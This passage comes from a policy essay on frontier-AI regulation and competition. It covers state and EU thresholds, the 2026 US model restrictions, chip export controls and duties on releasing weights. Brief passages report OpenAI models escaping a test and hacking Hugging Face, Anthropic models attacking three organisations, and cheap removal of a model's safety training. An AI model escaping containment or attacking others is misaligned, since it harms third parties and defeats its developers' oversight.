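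An open developer can do all of this. The law treats publishing weights as one way of deploying a model, and the framework's security measures apply to weights the developer has not released. The penalties are small. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

The legislature noted in the bill that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore requires what the incumbents already did, which costs them very little, while a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue has to start from nothing. Even so, the added burden is modest. If the extra work cost that company $5 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 1% of its revenue.

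New York has followed California closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act identified large developers by their training compute, and that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also uses California's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk says the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

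New York's regulator has more room to add to these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day they don't. In May 2026 the senator who introduced the amendment proposed a further bill to set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks, which would be a step from disclosure towards approval. California's thresholds could also change, since its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

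Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

The European Union's threshold is lower. Article 51 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can argue to the European Commission that its model does not pose a systemic risk. Low revenue does not exempt a developer, and the Act's partial exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk.

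### Four developers under these laws

The table applies the thresholds to Microsoft, two hypothetical open labs, and Alibaba, a Chinese company that publishes many open-weight models. The training figures are assumptions made to show how the rules work.

| Developer | Assumed position | California, and New York from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Revenue far above $500 million; trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | All duties, including the framework | Systemic-risk duties |
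| Small open lab | Revenue of $2 million; adapts other developers' models with little compute | None | No systemic-risk duties |
| Well-funded open lab | Revenue of $50 million, $2 billion from investors; trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Short report, incident reports, no false statements | Systemic-risk duties |
| Alibaba | Revenue far above $500 million; trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | All duties on paper, though hard to enforce | Systemic-risk duties if it offers the model there |

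Neither American law covers small open labs. California counts the compute that a developer has itself used or intends to use, so a group that makes modest changes to someone else's very large model does not seem to become a frontier developer. By the same reasoning, Microsoft would not take on a developer's duties just by selling access to a model OpenAI trained.

In America, the $500 million revenue test favours well-funded open labs to some extent. A company that gives its models away earns less from them than a closed lab with equally good ones, so it can stay under the threshold for longer. A lab owned by a rich parent company doesn't get this benefit, because California counts the revenue of affiliates. In Europe, an independent open lab would have the systemic-risk duties from its first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, even with only $50 million in revenue.

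Alibaba earns far too much to qualify for the revenue exemption. It wants to quintuple its annual cloud and AI revenue to $100 billion, which implies about $20 billion now. California's definitions make no exception for foreign companies, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from a developer that has no American business and posts its weights on a public website. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad, so it has more to lose than such a developer. An American open lab of the same size could not avoid the law.

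A compute threshold also misses developers that build highly capable models with less computation. Smith anticipated this problem in 2023, as did Anderljung and colleagues. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Open developers cannot count on the current exemptions to last, because they reflect a judgment about where the danger lies, and that judgment may change.

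### The restrictions of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, based on classified tests of hacking ability. The order sets no minimum size for the developer, and it states that nothing in the part establishing the framework authorises a mandatory licence or clearance.

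The administration had considered going further. According to Tech Policy Press, a draft from May allowed 90 days of review, and some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Trump postponed the signing in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, by then a former adviser, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

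Ten days after the order, the government compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received an export control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing the models. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

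Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws, and that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The directive gave no details, so outsiders could not judge who was right. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison 2026).

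Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote the company saying it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

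The public launch followed on 9 July, after more government testing. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. OpenAI did not legally need permission, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market and is unlikely to have felt free to ignore the request.

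Several observers concluded that the country now had a de facto licensing system. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser critical of its recent decisions, complained that it had "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power".

Smith's criticism was narrower. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, quotes him as saying in July that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which left businesses unable to plan. He thought the government was right to act on Fable 5 and that frontier models need assessment before release. By his account, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and export control was the only tool they had. His criticism fits his position in 2023, when Microsoft wanted a licensing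 agency with published requirements, whereas the government was now acting by letter and telephone call.

### Who gained and who lost

The events of June 2026 do not fit well with the view that licensing protects the leading labs, because those labs were the ones restricted. Anthropic could not sell its two best models for more than two weeks, though it could still sell others, including Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI had to hold back its new model for 13 days. Competitors had that time to catch up.

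Among customers, the approved partners benefited most because they could start building products on GPT-5.6 before competitors that the government had not approved. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview went to 20 partners, that Amazon's Bedrock service was one way to access it, and that Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned in a client note, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, that companies which rely on other firms' frontier models could get new capabilities later because of the order's review period.

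Customers outside the United States had the strongest reason to reconsider their reliance on American models. Jeremy Kahn, a colleague of Roytburg and Nolan, wrote that the British government was studying how losing access to frontier models would harm the country. According to Nolan, politicians across Europe called for less dependence on American technology. Smith thought they had misread an attempt to take the model away from everyone, but he accepted that people will not buy American services unless they are sure of the supply. A company that holds a model's weights on its own computers does not have this worry. The withdrawal therefore made open-weight models, including Chinese ones, more attractive, although it is unclear how many customers changed supplier because of it.

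In the short run, informal licensing probably helped open developers and the labs just behind the leaders. That could change if an open developer built a model as capable as Fable 5. The government could ask OpenAI to begin with 20 partners because OpenAI kept the weights. If an open lab had given its weights to 20 partners, any partner could have leaked them, as happened with LLaMA. A developer also cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The only useful request officials with the same fears could make of an open developer would be not to publish at all.

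Unwritten rules also favour companies with good access to officials. OpenAI stationed technical experts in Washington to answer the testers' questions, but a small lab would struggle to spare such staff. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that with no published criteria and no appeal, the government could decide which companies reach the market. A statute with clear tests and deadlines would still burden newcomers, but they could find out in advance what they had to do.

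### Sacks, Amodei and the size exemptions

The argument about motives returned in August 2026 on a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his 2025 accusation of regulatory capture, by which he meant strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

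Amodei replied on X that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training spend, or applied only to the most advanced models. He wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with the particular risks they bring.

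Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that developers would have to wait for approval of their models, while China would not impose the same delay on its own developers. In his summary, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

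Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even if the big chains find compliance easier. The comparison understates how much regulation could limit competition in AI, because opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model. A city can add a lot of paperwork and still get many new restaurants. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is closer. It has few large manufacturers, but he argued that regulation was not the main cause, and the same may be true of frontier AI.

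The disclosure laws do little to support Sacks's argument. California requires large developers to publish what the major ones were already publishing, so it seems unlikely that only Anthropic could comply. His point about approval queues is stronger, since GPT-5.6 spent almost two weeks in limited release even without a licensing agency. But a queue for frontier models would delay the leading labs first, including Anthropic.

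Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying a country's rules to any model people there can use, wherever its developer is based. That would work well against a foreign company selling access over the internet, but badly against weights that anyone can copy. An American open developer could then be worst off, bound by a licence while its customers download unlicensed Chinese models.

Amodei's reply is correct about small firms. The exemptions he lists would spare nearly all of them, as they do under California's law. They work less well for an open developer that reaches the frontier. The well-funded open lab in the table has only $50 million in revenue, so a revenue exemption would cover it. But it has spent too heavily on training to qualify for an exemption based on training costs, and a rule limited to the most advanced models would also apply to it. Meta and Alibaba would not qualify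 for any of the three exemptions if they trained a frontier model. Developers like these are the open competitors a closed lab has most reason to fear, because they can give away something close to what it sells.

The effect of losing the exemption depends on what the open lab must then do. If it only has to publish a safety framework and report incidents, complying takes some staff time, but if it needs permission to release, it may have to stop publishing its weights. Anthropic's June 2026 statement protesting the order went beyond disclosure and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a power would bind Anthropic too, as the order already had. But a closed lab that fails the test can add safeguards and try again, while an open lab may find it pointless to try again because its users can remove the safeguards.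 Amodei's promise to leave room for open-weight models would have to be written into that test, and his post did not explain how.

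## Control of chips and data centres

A government has to find out who is training frontier models before it can license them. A developer can keep its code secret, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building with a very large power supply. Few companies can make those chips. Suleyman and Bhaskar therefore wanted to use hardware chokepoints to slow AI development. The United States has regulated chips far more heavily than models, though mostly to hold back China.

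### The supply chain and its gatekeepers

The chain begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China by refusing export licences.

Chip design is less of a monopoly. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates chip ownership. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design alternatives. Nvidia would be reluctant to restrict access to its chips, because it earns more by selling to more customers.

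Most chip designers rely on contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan. American export rules already require these manufacturers to check their customers. The rules presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. In November 2026 the Commerce Department reduced the ways manufacturers can rebut that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. New foreign chip designers may now find it harder to get their chips made, which would benefit Nvidia.

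Cloud companies buy the finished chips and rent out time on them. ASML and TSMC do not sell AI models and have little reason to favour one developer over another. But Google designs its own chips, rents them to other developers and trains its Gemini models on them, so as a gatekeeper it would be checking its competitors.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI measures AI compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard training chip. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table takes company figures from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) and the Chinese share from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The table's other percentages assume a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents,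 because Google's 5 million is about a quarter of the total.

| Owner | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | just over 5% |

These figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, and their margins of error are wide. For example, Epoch AI puts Google's own chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100 equivalents.

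OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A rule that strengthens the cloud providers could therefore hurt the leading labs by leaving them fewer places to rent from.

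Smaller developers could still find chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. It also warns that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

The compute threshold in California's law, and in several federal rules, is 10²⁶ FLOP. To convert that into money, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and rents for $2 an hour:

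10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

A developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips.

The speed and the price are both assumptions, and newer chips change the result. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. At the same efficiency, the run would take about 30 million chip-hours and cost $60 million at $2 an hour. Faster chips normally rent for more, so the saving would be smaller, and at $4.60 an hour it would disappear. If H100s cost $3 an hour, the original run would cost about $210 million. A run at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost a tenth as much in each case, or $14 million on the original assumptions.

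A developer's computing budget has to cover experiments as well as the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments. A developer with $140 million for computing is therefore unlikely to cross the threshold, though one with $2 billion from investors could.

10²⁶ FLOP is no longer much computation for the leading labs. At the speed assumed above, all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could together have done that much in about 40 hours.

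### Three ways to control compute

An export limit restricts which countries and foreign companies may obtain chips. An American cloud company loses some foreign sites and customers but can keep building at home, while a cloud company based in a restricted country may be unable to expand at all. An American lab that rents its compute has less foreign capacity to choose from but is otherwise little affected. The effect on an open-weight developer depends on where it is. A developer in California can still buy chips, and may find them easier to get if foreign buyers drop out, while one in a restricted country has to apply for a licence, rent from a foreign cloud or use inferior chips.

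In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The cost is modest for a large provider, which already has contracts with big customers and knows how many chips they use. A small provider has to set up the same checks for fewer customers.

Reporting requirements are more awkward for labs that rent chips. Google and Amazon can already see how much compute Anthropic uses, and they would learn more if they had to ask what it is for. A requirement that covered only rented chips would also miss Google's own training runs. An October 2023 executive order covered both cases by requiring developers themselves to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

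Reporting requirements threaten open-weight developers least, because developers can report a training run and still publish the model. The danger is that cloud providers might turn away unfamiliar customers to avoid liability. They could be led to do so by warnings like the one in the 2025 export rules that providers could become accomplices if they helped certain foreign companies train an advanced closed model and the customer then exported the weights illegally.

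The most restrictive option is to allow large-scale AI work only in licensed data centres, as Microsoft proposed in 2023. The cost of qualifying is largely fixed, so it is higher per chip at small sites. If, for illustration, security cost $10 million a year per site, it would add $100 a year per chip at a site with 100,000 chips and $5,000 at a site with 2,000. A chip rented out at $2 an hour brings in about $17,500 a year, so the smaller site would spend 29% of its rent on security. Small sites would probably close or sell to large ones, leaving fewer suppliers for labs that rent and for open-weight developers. Open-weight developers would also lose customers who run models on their own servers.

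### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States came to combining these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. The administration also had a commercial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

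The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then set out exceptions. The text, BIS (2025), sorted destinations into three groups:

- Companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, could obtain chips for use in those countries with few restrictions.
- China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.
- All other countries had a ceiling for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each. A country could get up to twice as many if its government gave Washington security assurances.

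In countries with a ceiling, a buyer could import a small number of chips each year without a licence. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts the limit at 1,700 H100s.

Large cloud companies had a better option, "universal" status, which let a company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days and could not add conditions beyond those in the rule. A company with this status could put up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

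Because these limits were percentages, they allowed the largest companies the most chips. Google owned the equivalent of 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a 7% limit would have allowed it 350,000 in Brazil. Everyone who relied on ordinary licences there would have shared about 50,000. A Canadian cloud company with 20,000 chips could have used universal status to put 1,400 in Brazil, fewer than the small-order exception allowed.

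A Brazilian company could still seek "national" status, which the White House said would allow up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. But it would need separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate, and the bureau could add requirements or seek an agreement with the government first.

The conditions also suited companies with many chips. Data centres had to meet a high federal security standard and pass an outside assessment every year. Windows were not allowed around the servers, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. American cloud providers that serve government agencies already work to similar standards.

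Despite these privileges, the rule treated open weights leniently. It restricted the export of closed weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes, but expressly allowed developers to publish weights. OpenAI would have needed permission to put its best model's weights in some foreign data centres, while Meta could have posted weights for anyone to download.

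Better open models would also have loosened the restriction on closed ones. BIS exempted a closed model if its developer had used less computation to train it than it would take to match the most capable open model. Presumably BIS saw little point in restricting a model when anyone could download one as good.

Open-weight developers outside the allied group could still have had trouble training models. Companies with universal status could not train a restricted closed model for them without permission. A developer that promised to publish its weights might have avoided this restriction, but the cloud provider could not be sure in advance that the developer would keep its promise.

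Customers in countries with a ceiling could still use American models over the internet and rent American chips to run models. A Brazilian business that could not find a local supplier would probably have turned to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. That would have helped the cloud companies more than closed models, because the big clouds also host open-weight models, according to Epoch AI.

### Who objected

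Some companies that stood to receive these privileges objected. Oracle attacked the plan before it was published, and Nvidia called the finished rule misguided. In February 2025, Microsoft's Brad Smith asked the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the numerical ceilings, which he said would drive friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. European Union officials complained that the rule put some member states in the restricted group. Anthropic, which rents its chips, supported the rule and wanted a lower limit on the small orders allowed without a licence.

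Microsoft's and Oracle's objections count against the idea that the large cloud companies designed the rule to shut out rivals. The rule would have restricted them too, because they could previously build in countries such as Brazil and India without these limits. It would still have restricted their local competitors more, and might have entrenched the American cloud companies even though they opposed it. Smith's compromise would have removed the ceilings that hurt local competitors most, but kept the security requirements that large companies find easiest to meet.

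In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies. The government formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026. Since the rule never took full effect, nobody can measure what it would have done to competition.

### American export policy in 2026

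The Trump administration has loosened some controls on China and tightened others. In January 2026 it began to review sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register protected American buyers: shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and could not take manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. Nvidia's four or five largest buyers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, so they would get much of this protection, although an American start-up would also benefit. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers to stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

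On 31 May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that licence requirements also applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent abroad the chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

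A November 2026 rule narrowed this gap by requiring sellers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The new threshold is about 760 H100s, based on the figure of 1,700 H100s for the old small-order limit. Several linked data centres count as one. The rule's stated effect is to undermine the ability of such companies to train advanced models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It also requires data centres to look into who owns or controls their customers, which introduces a form of customer identification through export law.

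The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. This gives American clouds part of the advantage they would have had under the Diffusion Rule, although they lose some business because the limit on serving Chinese companies also applies to their foreign data centres.

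### Chinese open-weight developers under the controls

Advocates of controlling chips and data centres argue that it gives safety researchers more time to work. China is the best place to test this claim, because its developers have faced American chip controls since October 2022 and have published many of the leading open-weight models.

The controls have restricted the supply of chips. Chinese companies' share of world compute fell to just over 5%, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as their main source after tighter controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales in 2025. Smuggling falls far short of making up the difference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would be at most about 0.5% of the world total a year later. Epoch AI's figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so these companies have access to somewhat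 more compute than the figures show. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

Yet DeepSeek stayed close to the frontier. Its technical report for V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, puts the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is at most about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in early 2025 R1 was comparable to OpenAI's closed model of the time.

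V3 is weaker evidence about the present controls than it seems. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell to China until the US government tightened them a year later. The early controls therefore left a large gap. Later controls may take longer to have an effect, because developers can keep using the chips they already have. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and a developer that cannot buy more chips has to make up the difference with better methods.

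The November 2026 rule also leaves a gap. With 760 H100s, a developer could repeat V3's final training run in about five months without the data centre exceeding the limit. But training a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take more than ten years.

The evidence therefore suggests that the controls left Chinese developers with fewer chips and probably delayed some of their work, but that by 2025 they were at most a few months behind the American labs. Nobody knows how far they would have got with unlimited chips, and they might have overtaken those labs.

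The chip shortage may even have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights. A company that sells access to a closed model needs chips for every customer it serves, but customers and foreign clouds can run an open-weight model on their own chips. Chip controls may therefore hurt Chinese companies with closed models more than those that give their models away. Controls meant to contain powerful AI could then lead to more open release.

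The export controls also don't directly slow American labs, because none of them limits how many chips American companies can buy for use at home. Any delay they cause in China lengthens the American lead, which OpenAI or Anthropic could use for safety testing or for building the next model sooner. Slowing development itself would require limits on American companies' chips too.

### Large buyers and existing concentration

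Another reply is that controls on compute bind the largest buyers first. This is true of duties that begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, which small developers do not reach, but export rules have worked differently. The Diffusion Rule's percentage limits allowed more chips to companies with larger fleets, and the 2026 rule exempts American buyers in the five newly restricted countries, however many chips they own.

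Advocates can also say that a few companies owned most of the compute before any such rule. The five largest already had 63% in early 2024, and their share rose to 71% even though the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Controls on China contributed a little by keeping Chinese companies' share down. But if Chinese companies had owned three times as many chips at the end of 2025, with every other company's holdings unchanged, the five would still have had about 65%. The main cause is more likely that few companies can afford to build at this scale.

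Because a few companies dominate the cloud market, it matters more who vets developers. A law that relies on cloud providers to do it gives the job mostly to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Customers could instead register with a public agency, which would tell the provider only whether it may serve them. The provider would still see how many chips they use, but would not have to ask what they are building.

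The exclusion for American buyers is harder to justify on safety grounds. A Malaysian data centre that screens its customers as carefully as Microsoft does should pose a similar risk of passing chips to China. American officials can punish an American parent company more easily, which is a reason to inspect the Malaysian company more often, but not to keep requiring licences from a local company with a good record when Microsoft does not need them.

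## Limits on releasing model weights

Limits on release apply to finished models, whereas chip controls apply before training. Few of these limits mention openness, but a rule can still exclude open-weight models by requiring developers to do something after release that they can do only if they keep the weights to themselves. For example, Suleyman and Bhaskar propose that licence holders monitor live deployments.

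### What an open-weight developer can and cannot do

An open-weight developer can test a model before release just as a closed lab can, but its model may fail where a closed model with the same dangerous ability would pass. A closed lab can monitor use, run programs that screen requests for dangerous content, and ban users. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that all of these depend on control over access. Without that control, an open-weight developer has to rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but which people who have the weights can often reverse easily. A realistic test of an open-weight model therefore has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards.

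Open developers can comply with a duty to report incidents if it covers only the incidents they learn about. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. An open developer will discover fewer incidents because it cannot see what people do with their copies of its model. Closed labs can also miss incidents at first. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Anthropic later reported that its own models had attacked three organisations. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, both companies found out only days or weeks afterwards.

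A developer that posts weights for download cannot identify everyone who uses them. It can ask people to register first, but registered users can pass copies on, as happened with LLaMA. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, so they could check customers who run open models, but not people who run them on their own hardware.

If a safeguard turns out to be faulty, an open developer can publish a corrected version, and many businesses would install it, but people who want to exploit the fault can keep the old version.

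Recalling a released model is the hardest duty for an open developer to meet. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. A closed lab could obey such an order by switching off its servers. An open developer could take down its own download page and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. If the law punished developers for those copies, few would risk publishing a model it covered.

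The effect of liability for modified versions depends on how far it extends. Suppose people publish 10,000 modified versions of a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $1 billion in damage. An original developer liable for all of them would face an expected cost of $10 million a year, a fifth of the revenue of an open lab earning $50 million. A closed lab that lets customers modify its models can inspect the customers' training data and refuse the riskiest requests.

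### How California's vetoed bill handled these duties

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights from theft, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that publishes its weights could have met all of these requirements, although protecting weights from theft serves little purpose once they are public.

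The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open developers feared that they would have to shut down every copy in the world. Legislators amended the definition to cover only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so an open developer could comply by switching off the copies on its own servers.

Developers still had the difficult duty of taking reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

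Removing safeguards costs far less than that. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model on a single chip for less than $200. Suleyman had doubted that year whether users could do this easily. SB 1047 would still have required a model's original developer to take reasonable care to prevent harm from a version with its safeguards removed.

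The bill would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A closed lab could have cited its monitoring to argue that the risk was acceptable, while an open developer could have cited only the model's limited abilities. That would have been enough for a model with little dangerous ability. The bill would therefore have restricted open release more as the danger grew, but nobody knew how much risk a court would find unreasonable, and open developers would have faced that uncertainty for derivatives they had never seen.

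Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. California's 2025 law left out both the shutdown requirement and the duty of care over derivatives.

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on their models. Like closed developers, they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

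To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so models released under them do not seem to qualify.

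The exemption stops at the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is probably above it. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters active at any moment, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, gave the number of active parameters as 104 billion:

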